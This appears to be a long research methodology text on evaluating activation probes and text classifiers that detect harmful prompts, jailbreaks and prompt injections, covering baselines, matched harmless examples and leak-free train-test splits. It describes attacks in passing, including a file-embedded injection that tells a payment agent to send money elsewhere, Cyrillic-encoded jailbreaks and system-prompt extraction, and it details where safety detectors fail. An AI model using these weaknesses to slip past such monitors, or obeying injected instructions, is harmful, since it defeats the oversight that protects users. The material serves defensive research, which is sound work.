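Text-only classifiers don't always separate the classes so well. On XSTest, a set of prompts that uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, Tsatsos's text-only scores ranged from 0.508 for length to 0.728 for character n-grams. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same synthetic data as a probe did significantly worse on the evaluation datasets. A probe that clearly beats such a classifier is using something that a weighted count of words and phrases misses. That could be harm, but it could also be writing style or the order of a template's parts.

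*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) treats the score of a TF-IDF classifier as a lower bound on how much the wording reveals about the class. A poor score from one text classifier does not rule out a confound in the wording, because a better classifier might find it.

### The embedding layer and sentence encoders

A language model first looks up a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each token. In models such as Llama, this vector does not depend on the rest of the prompt. A probe on the average of these vectors gets roughly the same information as a bag-of-words classifier. The probe's advantage is that words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings, so what it learns about "gun" may carry over to "rifle".

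Averaging the token embeddings matters because chat software usually adds the same closing tokens to every prompt. The last token's embedding is then identical for all prompts and gives an AUROC of 0.5, even if the words alone would separate the classes. Using it as the baseline would make the later layers look far too good.

If a probe on a later layer beats the averaged embeddings, the model's computation has made information available that a weighted sum of separate tokens does not provide. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports an example from emotion classification, where chance was 10%. A TF-IDF classifier reached 54.6% accuracy and a probe on the embeddings 54.5%, while a probe on layer 11 reached 63.6%. So about nine percentage points came from the way the model had combined the words. The gain may be small when the words alone already separate the classes well. Wang and colleagues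 found that a malicious-prompt probe on one Gemma model's first layer after the embeddings already scored 94.2% on familiar data.

The strongest baseline in common use is a sentence encoder, a separate and often smaller language model trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on four models with three text baselines, including the encoder E5. The task was to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs further processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right on all three.

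| Classifier | Main test | Requests with misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and character n-grams | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| E5 encoder | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |

One of the misleading requests asks how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock". The title suggests that the answer has to be looked up, but the request already gives the number. On such requests, the probes' lead over the best baseline grew from at least 6 points to about 20, which is good evidence that they used information that these baselines couldn't. Their accuracy still fell by about a third, so they also depended partly on wording.

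A sentence encoder used as a baseline captures more than surface features, because it is itself a language model. It may represent the difference between asking how a poison works and asking how to poison someone. If it matches a harmful-prompt probe, both may be detecting harm. That result would show that the information isn't special to the model under study, and that a company could run the encoder as a filter instead. If the probe does better, the model it reads may simply be larger or better trained than the encoder.

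This problem has no complete solution. The model computes its activations from the prompt, so a powerful enough text classifier could always match the probe, if necessary by running a copy of the model. Researchers who claim that a probe does better than text alone should therefore name the text classifier it beat.

### The margin over the strongest baseline

A good rule is to report the probe's score minus the score of the strongest baseline:

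margin = AUROC of the probe − highest AUROC among the baselines

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, made this their headline statistic and treated a margin of zero or less as a result worth reporting. They studied detectors for cases that break a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. They compared a difference-of-means direction with the strongest bag-of-words model that never saw the rule, on seven public benchmarks:

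| Benchmark | Bag of words | Activation direction | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 | +0.056 |
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 | −0.198 |
| SafePyramid | over 0.90 | 0.871 | negative |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 | −0.014 |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 | −0.179 |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 | +0.030 |
| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 | +0.054 |

Sadhu and colleagues concluded that the first four benchmarks cannot show whether a detector applies the rule, because a classifier can get most of the answers right without the rule. They called CompliBench borderline and accepted only the last two.

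Sadhu and colleagues also removed an obvious clue to the label from the published OmniCompliance cases, the statement of the outcome, such as a fine for privacy violations. The direction's score fell only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the rest of the text still revealed the label. They expect this to happen wherever someone fixes the label before writing the text. Many harmful-prompt collections may have the same problem, since their creators ask a person or a language model to write a harmful prompt or a harmless one.

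The probe's margin depends on which baselines the researcher tries. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe that predicts a language model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe beat TF-IDF by 0.11, but it beat a classifier based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its output, by only 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to +0.141). Comparing the probe with TF-IDF alone would have made the activations look much more valuable.

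A confidence interval for the margin should come from a paired comparison, because both classifiers are tested on the same prompts and tend to get the same ones wrong. In a paired bootstrap, the researcher draws a new test set from the original at random with replacement, scores both classifiers on it, and records the difference between their scores. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

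Picking the best layer inflates a probe's margin over the baselines. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared the best of 29 layers with the best of four prompt-based baselines. The highest of 29 noisy scores tends to exceed the highest of four even if the activations add nothing, so Kazei warns against reading much into margins of a couple of percentage points. The margin was only 2.4 points for a probe of whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer a question correctly, and a more convincing 7.4 points for a probe of whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer.

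A probe's margin over the baseline is least informative when the baseline is nearly perfect. Noël's baseline has an AUROC of 0.993, so even a flawless probe could gain only 0.007. With 100 prompts in each class, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives that AUROC a standard error of about 0.006, so the largest possible gain is barely bigger than the standard error.

Equal margins also mean different things at different heights. Tsatsos converts an AUROC into the distance between the average scores of the two classes, measured in units of their spread:

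d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the formula assumes that the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread. The margins on OmniCompliance and IFEval in the table above are almost the same, but the direction raised d′ nearly three times as much on OmniCompliance (from 1.78 to 2.35) as on IFEval (from 0.26 to 0.46).

Reporting d′ beside the AUROC corrects for this compression, but it can't add information that the test set lacks. When a baseline misranks only 70 pairs in 10,000, a few odd prompts can determine whether the probe looks better than the baseline, so the researcher needs a harder test set.

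### When a baseline matches the probe

If a word-count classifier matches a probe, the test can't show whether the probe detects harm or wording, because a detector of either would get the same score. Wang and colleagues found that n-gram classifiers did about as well as their probes, but investigating what the probes relied on took further experiments.

Two detectors can have the same score for different reasons. Sadhu and colleagues tested their activation direction and a TF-IDF classifier on eleven datasets, each time leaving the test dataset out of the training data. Both averaged 0.728. On OmniCompliance, however, the direction scored 0.783 and TF-IDF 0.523, while on a set of legal questions the direction scored 0.549 and TF-IDF 0.865. Anyone who saw only the averages might have concluded that the direction was just measuring word frequencies and using more compute to do it.

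Kale and Vishwanath's probes had also picked up part of the injection, but the original test was too easy to show it. When the test instead compared each injection with the same moment without it, the probes' median AUROC was 0.87 in familiar applications, well above the 0.65 to 0.75 of the seven conversation statistics.

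## Build harmless examples that differ from the attacks only in harm

A detector's score depends on the harmless examples as much as on the harmful ones. *TERM* (2026) tested whether attention entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its attention over a prompt, separates AdvBench's harmful requests from harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were school maths problems in one comparison and ordinary instructions in another. The harmful prompts were the same in both, but the AUROC was lower at many layers with the instructions, and near or below 0.5 at some.

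Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *What Intermediate Layers Know*. Their detector, which uses changes in a model's uncertainty about the next token over the course of a prompt, separated harmful requests less well from JailbreakBench's harmless requests, which resemble the harmful ones in style, than from two other harmless collections.

Researchers still often use harmless examples that are easy to tell apart from the attacks. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) trained probes on 300 harmful requests from HEx-PHI and 300 harmless ones from Alpaca. The probes were about 98% accurate before and after fine-tuning, and the paper concludes that fine-tuning did not impair the model's ability to recognise harmful requests. But a probe that had only learned to recognise Alpaca requests might have been just as accurate.

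A matched negative is a harmless example built to differ from a harmful one only in harm. Few studies fully achieve this. The simplest approach matches only prompt length, and the most thorough puts harmful and harmless requests into the same attack templates.

### Matching lengths

Histogram matching divides prompts into length ranges and takes equally many from each class in each range. If, as before, 80% of the imaginary study's 500 harmful prompts and 20% of its 500 harmless prompts are long, it has 400 long and 100 short harmful prompts, and 100 long and 400 short harmless ones. Keeping 100 from each of these four groups leaves 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts with the same mix of lengths. To keep all 500 harmful prompts, the team would need 400 long harmless ones, and would have to search about 2,000 prompts from the chat log to find them.

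In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) matched benchmark questions to user requests by length, using 30 length ranges. Before matching, the median benchmark question was 248 characters long and the median user request was 113. Matching left 1,076 prompts in each class, with similar lengths.

Devbunova matched character counts, but models process tokens, and unusual characters in an attack can change the number of tokens per character. Zhang and colleagues found that swapping letters for Cyrillic lookalikes roughly quadruples this number. An encoded prompt and a plain one with equal character counts would therefore have very different token counts.

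Researchers who write new examples can set the lengths in advance. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) generated harmful and sound answers to medical and financial questions, and assigned length and the amount of hedging to each batch independently of the label. Half the harmful answers were harmful because they left something out and half because they recommended something dangerous, so a classifier could not succeed just by distinguishing answers that urged action from those that urged caution.

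Matching prompts by length removes only one confound. *Skin-Deep* (2026) matched 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts by token count, but took the harmful ones from AdvBench, HarmBench and BeaverTails and the harmless ones from Alpaca and OASST, so every prompt's label could still be predicted from its source.

### Pairing requests by topic

A probe trained on JailbreakBench's theme-matched pairs can't do well just by noticing that a prompt is about, say, defamation.

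The benefit is easy to see with a difference-of-means direction. Suppose the activation for the harmless request in pair i is tᵢ, which reflects the topic, and harm adds the same vector h to it. Then

(tᵢ + h) − tᵢ = h

for every pair, and the topics cancel. In practice, the requests in a pair also differ in other ways. Write δ for whatever else tends to differ in the same direction across pairs. The mean difference is then h + δ, and adding more pairs written in the same way will not remove δ. In JailbreakBench, δ includes the effect of the harmful requests' slightly greater length.

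Harmful and harmless requests matched by theme may still differ in topic. For the theme of defamation, the harmful request could ask for a false story about a politician, and the harmless one could ask about the history of libel law. If harmful requests consistently name people and harmless ones don't, a probe can learn to detect names.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, used topic-matched requests to study attacks spread over several messages. They also built a control direction by placing the same number of harmless filler messages before the harmful and harmless requests, which matched position in the conversation as well as topic. Their highest AUROCs came from a third direction, built by comparing the last message of an attack with the last message of a benign dialogue. The original requests in that comparison match in topic, but by the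 last message the two conversations may differ in many other ways.

Pairs also make it possible to measure the share of harmful requests that score above their own harmless counterparts. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests in three pairs score 0.9 and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful request scores higher in every pair, but the AUROC is only 6/9, or about 0.67, because topic affects the scores more than harm does. The within-pair share makes a weak harm signal easier to see, but the AUROC is a better guide to how a deployed detector will perform, because the detector scores each request without its counterpart.

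Closely matched prompts can still differ in an obvious cue. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. In each pair, one prompt presented a task as a test and the other presented it as a user's request. The paper argues that the matching makes the probe unlikely to capture unrelated features. But some of the test versions mention a benchmark or test, so the direction could respond to those words without representing the more general idea of being tested.

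### Sharing the alarming words

The next step is to use the attack's vocabulary in harmless examples. XSTest does this by hand for harmful requests. *InjecGuard* (2024) describes a partly automatic method for prompt injections. The researchers ranked words by frequency in a collection of injections and in a collection of ordinary prompts, and computed

Δr(w) = rank among ordinary prompts − rank among injections

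If "ignore" were the 40th most common word in the injections and the 2,500th in the ordinary prompts, the difference in rank of 2,460 would make it a likely trigger for false alarms. After unsuitable words were removed from the list, a language model wrote harmless sentences around the rest. The resulting dataset, NotInject, has 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three.

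NotInject contains no attacks, so on its own it can only measure false positives. A detector that never flags anything would get a perfect result. Its examples share individual words with attacks, but a detector could still tell the two apart by phrases and layout, which make up most of an attack template.

### Crossing harm with format

In a crossed design, harm and format vary independently. The imaginary team can redesign its study by writing a harmless counterpart for each of its 50 harmful requests, on the same topic and with similar words and length, and putting all 50 through the same 10 templates. It should also keep every request without a template:

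| | In a template | Without a template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 50 × 10 = 500 | 50 |
| Harmless counterparts | 50 × 10 = 500 | 50 |

In the original study, a detector that recognised only the ten wrappers would have had an AUROC of 1.00. Here its scores have the same distribution in both classes, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The same is true of any detector whose score depends only on the wrapper, even if it scores some wrappers higher than others.

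The four groups also show how much of the original result came from the templates. Suppose the team projects its activations onto the old probe's direction and gets these averages:

| | In a template | Without a template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Harmless counterparts | 3.4 | 0.4 |

The original study compared harmful requests in templates with harmless prompts outside them. Here those groups score 4.0 and 0.4, a gap of 3.6. Putting a harmless request into a template raises its score by 3.0, and making the templated request harmful adds only 0.6. The probe does respond to harm, but five-sixths of the gap comes from the template. Without templates, harm raises the score by 0.8, so the templates may also hide some of the effect of harm.

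Crossing requests with framings is easy when the framing is a wrapper that can hold any request, and harder when the attack builds a story around one. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to rewrite prompts with a new goal in the same framing or a new framing for the same goal. This produced 5,286 prompts including the originals, and adding the goals with no framing brought the total to 6,269. The paper notes that not every goal makes a coherent prompt with every framing. Researchers can therefore choose framings separately for each pair of harmful and harmless requests, as long as both requests in a pair get the same ones.

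Farzam and colleagues built their detector to look for unusual framing, so it would probably flag harmless requests framed like attacks. These false positives may be acceptable in a filter, since few ordinary users write such prompts. But if the detector does flag them, its score is evidence that it detects attack framing, and only weak evidence that it detects harm.

### Probes for whether a prompt is a test

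Devbunova's experiment clearly shows what crossing can reveal, although it concerns evaluation awareness, not harm. Benchmark questions look different from ordinary user requests, often with a fixed layout and lettered answers. Researchers had trained probes to distinguish the two and interpreted high accuracy as evidence that models can detect when someone is testing them.

Devbunova collected four kinds of prompt. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the user requests were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote some of the user requests as benchmark questions. The test prompts in a conversational format were opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue.

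The standard probe learned from benchmark questions and length-matched user requests, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B at the last token. The other probe learned from all four kinds. The results at layer 24 were as follows:

| Share classified as "evaluation" | Standard training | Crossed training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
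| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified almost every user request as a test once the request was laid out like one. The figure was nearly the same at the other reported layers. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without the layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure, not formality. Matching the lengths had not prevented this.

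If the probe is meant to guess how a prompt will look to a reader, the 94.5% may not all be mistakes, because a multiple-choice question is arguably more likely to be a test, whoever first asked it. That still wouldn't show that the probe had found something beyond layout, because layout alone was enough to fit the standard training data.

The success of crossed training is less certain. Both kinds of user request came from ShareGPT and none of the test prompts did, so a probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT's subject matter. The MuTual prompts are also doubtful as tests, since an opening line without the rest of the dialogue doesn't ask the model to solve anything. Perfect accuracy on them suggests that the probe may have recognised the dataset they came from. Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 test prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which test safety rather than ability, and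 neither probe classified any of them as evaluation.

Devbunova therefore varied format independently of the label but left source confounded with the label. A stronger experiment would take test prompts and user requests from the same collection, or at least test the probe on collections not used to train it.

### Clean twins and look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath applied matched negatives to prompt injection. In the standard evaluation described earlier, seven statistics about the conversation performed almost as well as the probes. The researchers therefore built several versions of each attack, all set at the same point in the same task.

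In one task, a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the agent opens the file that contains it. An attacker has added a formatted block to the file, signed with the user's name, that tells the agent to send money elsewhere. The other versions change only this added text:

| Version | What the file contains | Should a probe flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | The formatted block with the attacker's request | Yes |
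| Plain-text attack | The attacker's request without the block | Yes |
| Clean twin | Only the bill | No |
| Look-alike | The same block, saying that a planning review has moved to Friday | No |
| Harmless instruction | A sentence asking a human reader to bring a laptop to a workshop | No |

A probe that flags the clean twin must be responding to something other than the injection, such as the stage of the conversation. If it flags the look-alike but not the twin, it is responding to the formatting or to the presence of added text.

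Kale and Vishwanath then added clean twins, look-alikes, plain-text attacks and all other moments from attack-free runs to the training data. They did not train on harmless instructions. To separate the effect of the data from that of the classifier, they also trained their own logistic regression on the standard data. These are the median shares flagged across six models, at the default threshold of 0.5:

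| Probe | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Plain-text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar applications** | | | | |
| Standard probe | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Their classifier, standard data | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| Their classifier, matched negatives | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |
| **New applications** | | | | |
| Standard probe | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% |
| Their classifier, standard data | 39% | 81% | 58% | 89% |
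| Their classifier, matched negatives | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% |

In familiar applications, false alarms fell sharply and the probe still caught nearly all the plain-text attacks. The median AUROC for separating real attacks from their clean twins rose from 0.87 to 0.92 with the new classifier and to 0.98 with the new data. All three probes scored about 1.00 on the standard evaluation, so it could not have shown the improvement.

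The researchers also added each kind of example separately, keeping the classifier and layer fixed. The first three columns of figures are for familiar applications:

| Added to the standard data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks caught in new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% | 85% | 87% |
| Clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% | 83% |
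| Clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% | 76% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% | 60% |
| Clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% | 56% |
| Everything | 17% | 11% | 33% | 58% |

Adding the same number of clean moments from other positions helped much less than adding twins, so the benefit did not come simply from having more harmless data. Adding twins did little to reduce errors on look-alikes, and adding look-alikes only partly reduced errors on twins. Each kind of harmless example mainly removed the shortcut it was designed to remove.

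Adding look-alikes reduced the share of plain-text attacks caught in new applications from 87% to 60% (last column). Part of this drop occurs because the matched probe's scores are lower in applications it has not seen, so fewer attacks pass the threshold. The matched probe still ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins slightly better than the same classifier did with standard data (median AUROC of 0.85 against 0.82).

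Whether it caught more real attacks in new applications depended on the model. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, it caught 82% of attacks on Gemma-4-31B, while the standard probe caught 30%. Both caught 91% on gpt-oss-20b. On Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, it caught 58% and the standard probe caught 62%.

The look-alikes in the training data all used one template. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other templates, the matched probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 92% for the same classifier trained on standard data. This is a large improvement, but the matched probe flagged only 11% of harmless notices in the look-alikes' template. The training data contained the other two templates only in attacks, so the probe could still treat them as signs of an attack. The imaginary team should therefore put its harmless requests through all ten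 templates.

Even these examples leave a cue unmatched. AgentDojo reuses the same attacker account, such as a bank account number, throughout each application, and a probe could learn to recognise it. In new applications, where that account doesn't appear, the matched probe's AUROC against clean twins was 0.92, down from 0.98. The missing account may explain some of the drop, although much else changes between applications.

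Even with matched data, the model's activations may not be needed to detect attacks. A TF-IDF classifier, which uses only the text, flagged 81% of look-alikes in familiar applications when trained on the standard data, but only 4% when trained on the matched data. It also distinguished real attacks from clean twins at least as well as the probe did. Researchers therefore still need a text-only baseline after building better negatives.

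### The template-only arm

An attack often changes several things about a prompt at once. In their encoded prompts, Zhang and colleagues stated that the request was in code, then gave it with Cyrillic lookalikes in place of some letters. If a model treats these prompts differently from plain ones, the statement or the letters could be the reason.

To separate them, the researchers added a template-only arm, which made the same announcement but left the request in ordinary letters. They ran it on all the JailbreakBench pairs. The outcome was refusal, so the experiment measures the models' behaviour and not their activations. The harm gap is

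Δ = refusal rate for harmful requests − refusal rate for harmless requests

and the loss caused by the attack splits into two parts:

Δ_plain − Δ_encoded = (Δ_plain − Δ_template) + (Δ_template − Δ_encoded)

The first part is the effect of the template, and the second is the effect of the characters once the template is there.

| Model | Plain text | Template only | Template and Cyrillic letters | Lost to template | Lost to characters |
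|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

Llama refused 10% of the harmless requests in plain text and 83% after the announcement, although every word was still readable. Someone who compared only plain and encoded prompts would probably have attributed the whole loss to the Cyrillic letters, which would have been about right for Qwen but not for Llama. With 100 prompts in each group, the smaller effects are uncertain, and the character effect for Tülu is not clearly different from zero.

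Zhang and colleagues did not test Cyrillic letters without the announcement, so the letters might have a different effect on their own. Adding that condition would cover every combination of template and characters. The same subtraction works in an activation study if the researcher replaces the refusal rate with the probe's average score.

Papers in this literature have rarely included harmless requests in an attack's format. Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers on attacks that transform the prompt; nine included no harmless requests, and one used a single harmless prompt. Only Handa and colleagues (2025) reported how often transformed harmless requests counted as unsafe. They rewrote 50 AdvBench requests to be safe while keeping the alarming vocabulary, and the rate reached 40% on one model.

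### When rewriting adds new cues

When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user requests as benchmark questions, it sometimes filled in the answer. Devbunova removed these answers, thinking they might explain the probe's errors, but the errors increased. The standard probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation with the answers present and 94–95% without them. The leaked answers had made the rewrites look less like real benchmark questions, which hid much of the format effect. Because an artefact can make a confound look smaller as well as larger, researchers need to read samples of the rewritten prompts even when the result looks reassuring.

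A language model's writing style is a harder cue to remove. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model had written a text. The classifiers did about as well after another model had paraphrased the text or translated it into Chinese, and they stayed well above chance on summaries. Paraphrasing model-written counterparts is therefore unlikely to hide their origin from a probe.

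It is better to have the same author write both the harmful and the harmless examples. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, gave two instances of GPT-4o the same sentences from old books and a definition of a concept, such as envy. One instance wrote a version that contained the concept and the other wrote a version that did not, both imitating the structure of the original. A separate classifier then checked the labels, and the researchers kept only pairs with opposite labels. This removes the difference in authorship, but the two instances still had different instructions. When writing harmful requests, the model may also soften them or add warnings, which would mark only the harmful class.

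A probe can also learn too little from very similar pairs. Suppose every harmless counterpart keeps the dangerous object and changes the verb, so that "build a bomb" becomes "defuse a bomb". The difference-of-means direction is the average effect of these edits, so it contains the contrast between the verbs and nothing about the object. A probe trained this way could miss a request for a list of bomb parts, which has no such verb. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows that when editors change a text's label by altering only some of the features that matter, a classifier trained on the edited examples can do worse on new data than one trained without them.

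Experiments on other language tasks give some support to this worry. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) studied classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers trained on minimally edited examples performed about as well on a new dataset as those trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. The paper accepts that edited examples are useful for testing. A team that can produce only a few dozen carefully matched pairs should therefore reserve them for the test set first. Before using any for training, it should vary how it writes the counterparts.

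## Keep shared templates, requests and sources out of the test data

Even well-matched examples can give a misleading score if the training and test data have too much in common. A random split ensures only that no prompt appears in both sets. Researchers often make prompts by combining requests with templates, rewording earlier prompts or merging public collections, so a test prompt can still share a template, request or source with a training prompt.

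### What a random split shares

The most visible overlap between training and test data comes from shared attack templates. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) built prompt injections from templates and trained a text classifier on them. After a random split, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt, and the classifier was 100% accurate.

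In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) changed only the reference data of a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. At a threshold meant to give 5% false positives, MTK on Llama-3 caught 0.2% of prompts from a jailbreak family called SAA. When they replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with SAA-format prompts, none of them from the test set, MTK caught every SAA prompt. Swapping in 200 ordinary harmful prompts instead left detection at 0.2%. On Mistral, however, adding the SAA-format prompts lowered detection from 43.8% to 32.4%.

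A detector can also succeed by recognising a request it saw in training. The published SAA prompts all contain the same request and differ mainly in a suffix, so any split puts that request in both the training and test data. Tehabsim and colleagues rebuilt the SAA prompts with 850 different requests. MTK's AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.851 on Llama-3 and from 0.850 to 0.745 on Vicuna, but hardly changed on the other two models. The researchers did not re-optimise the suffixes for the new requests, which may explain some of the drop.

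Near-duplicate prompts have the same effect, even without a shared template. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), over 45% of AdvBench's prompts are near-identical to others at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. After a random split of AdvBench, most test prompts therefore have a close match in the training data.

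Datasets with different names can share prompts too. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that 196 of 1,000 test prompts from BeaverTails overlapped with a safety training corpus, 185 of them exactly. For AdvBench, the overlap was 2 in 520. Searching for copies helps but can miss many. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a detector whose training data still overlapped with 21.3% of one benchmark's test prompts after a removal procedure. The audit that found this overlap could not detect translated copies or copies disguised with unusual characters.

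A random split puts the same source datasets in both the training and test data, so a cue that separates AdvBench from Alpaca, such as final punctuation, works equally well on both. It may not work on other datasets. Llorente-Saguer found no final punctuation on the HarmBench prompts, so a rule that flags final punctuation would have an AUROC of about 0.5 for HarmBench against Alpaca.

### Holding out requests and templates

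The imaginary team put each of 50 harmful requests into 10 templates and randomly chose 100 of the resulting 500 prompts for testing. For each test prompt, the training data contains on average about seven other versions of the same request and 39 other prompts in the same template. The chance that the training data contains no other version of a given test prompt's request is less than one in a million.

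A grouped split keeps related prompts in the same part of the data. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares classifiers that judge whether a model's response is harmful, using responses from 16 models to the same questions. It keeps all rows with the same question together, so a classifier can't score well by remembering which questions tend to draw harmful answers. Standard software can make grouped splits while keeping the mix of classes similar in every part.

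If the team holds out 10 requests, it has 400 harmful prompts for training and 100 for testing, but every test prompt still uses a familiar template. If it holds out two templates instead, the numbers are the same, but every test request is familiar. Holding out both at once divides the prompts as follows:

| | 8 training templates | 2 held-out templates |
|---|---|---|
| 40 training requests | 320, used for training | 80, discarded |
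| 10 held-out requests | 80, discarded | 20, used for testing |

The team has to leave 160 prompts out of the main test because each shares either its request or its template with the training data. These prompts can still serve as two extra tests, one with new requests in familiar templates and one with familiar requests in new templates. If the probe does well on the first test but badly on the second, it probably relies on the templates.

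With only 20 harmful test prompts and 100 harmless ones, the AUROC is based on 2,000 pairs, so a single harmful prompt that scores below every harmless one lowers it by 0.05. To use every harmful prompt for testing, the team can divide the requests into five groups of 10 and the templates into five pairs, then repeat the procedure for all 25 combinations. Each harmful prompt is then tested once, by a probe trained on neither its request nor its template. Fitting 25 linear probes takes little time once the team has saved the activations.

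If the team uses the crossed design, which puts harmless counterparts through the same templates, it should keep each harmful request and its counterpart on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise a probe that has learned to associate the topic with harm will tend to flag the harmless counterpart, and the test will make the probe look worse than it is.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a similar design. The researchers split 808 harmful requests in half before applying 12 attacks to each, and used only five of the attacks for training. The test half therefore contains new requests under both the five training attacks and the other seven.

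Holding out the requests alone may reveal nothing. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, studied attacks that try to make a model disclose its confidential system prompt. They had 212 system prompts and 83 attack templates, and held out 30% of each. Their detector adds a sentence to the input, such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt", and reads how probable the model finds each word of it. A simpler version reads the probabilities of the last 20 tokens of the input itself. Neither uses activations, but the same splits would work for a probe. These are the AUROCs on Llama-3.1-8B:

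| Test data | Last 20 tokens | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar system prompts and templates | 0.954 | 0.989 |
| New system prompts | 0.961 | 0.980 |
| New templates | 0.611 | 0.977 |
| New system prompts and templates | 0.624 | 0.975 |

The simpler detector performed excellently until it was tested on new templates. The detector that used the added sentence held up much better, but every harmless query in all four tests came from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries, so a detector that had learned to recognise search queries would also have passed. Replacing the added sentence with one about planning a weekend trip lowered the AUROC on the hardest test by 0.178 on average across models. The average was still above 0.76, so some of the separation doesn't depend on what the sentence means.

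### Testing on transformed copies

Researchers often fit a direction on plain prompts and test it on encoded versions of the same prompts. This test looks demanding because the encoded prompts contain characters that the plain ones lack. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on the JailbreakBench pairs, the direction separated encoded harmful prompts from encoded harmless ones almost perfectly on all four models.

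They later withdrew the result. When they left the test items out of the fit, the AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, below each model's score on held-out plain prompts. With training sets of equal size, including the plain versions of the test items raised the AUROC by 0.19 to 0.38.

An extreme case shows how this can happen. Suppose harm has no effect on the activations, and the activation of prompt i is just a vector eᵢ that is unique to that prompt. Suppose also that these vectors are all at right angles to one another and have the same squared length E. With 100 prompts in each class, the difference of means is

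w = (sum of eᵢ over harmful prompts − sum of eᵢ over harmless prompts) / 100

Projecting a training prompt onto w gives E/100 if the prompt is harmful and −E/100 if it is harmless, because all the other terms vanish. (w is not normalized, but this doesn't affect the ranking.) The direction therefore separates the training prompts perfectly, although it contains no information about harm. If encoding adds the same vector c to every activation, it shifts every score by the same amount, so the AUROC on the encoded copies is still 1.00. A new prompt's vector is at right angles to all the old ones, so all new prompts get the same score and the AUROC is 0.5.

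Real activations are less tidy, but with thousands of coordinates and only 200 prompts, a direction can easily capture a lot about individual prompts. The problem is worst when the model can decode an encoded prompt, because its activation then stays close to the plain version's.

Zhang and colleagues compared their probes' scores with scores on encodings that the models could not read. This check missed the overlap between training and test data because the activations of unreadable copies are far from those of the originals, so a probe trained on the originals detects little in them. The same risk arises when researchers test a probe on translations or paraphrases of its training prompts. They can avoid it by assigning each prompt and all its versions to either the training set or the test set before fitting anything.

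### Holding out kinds of attack

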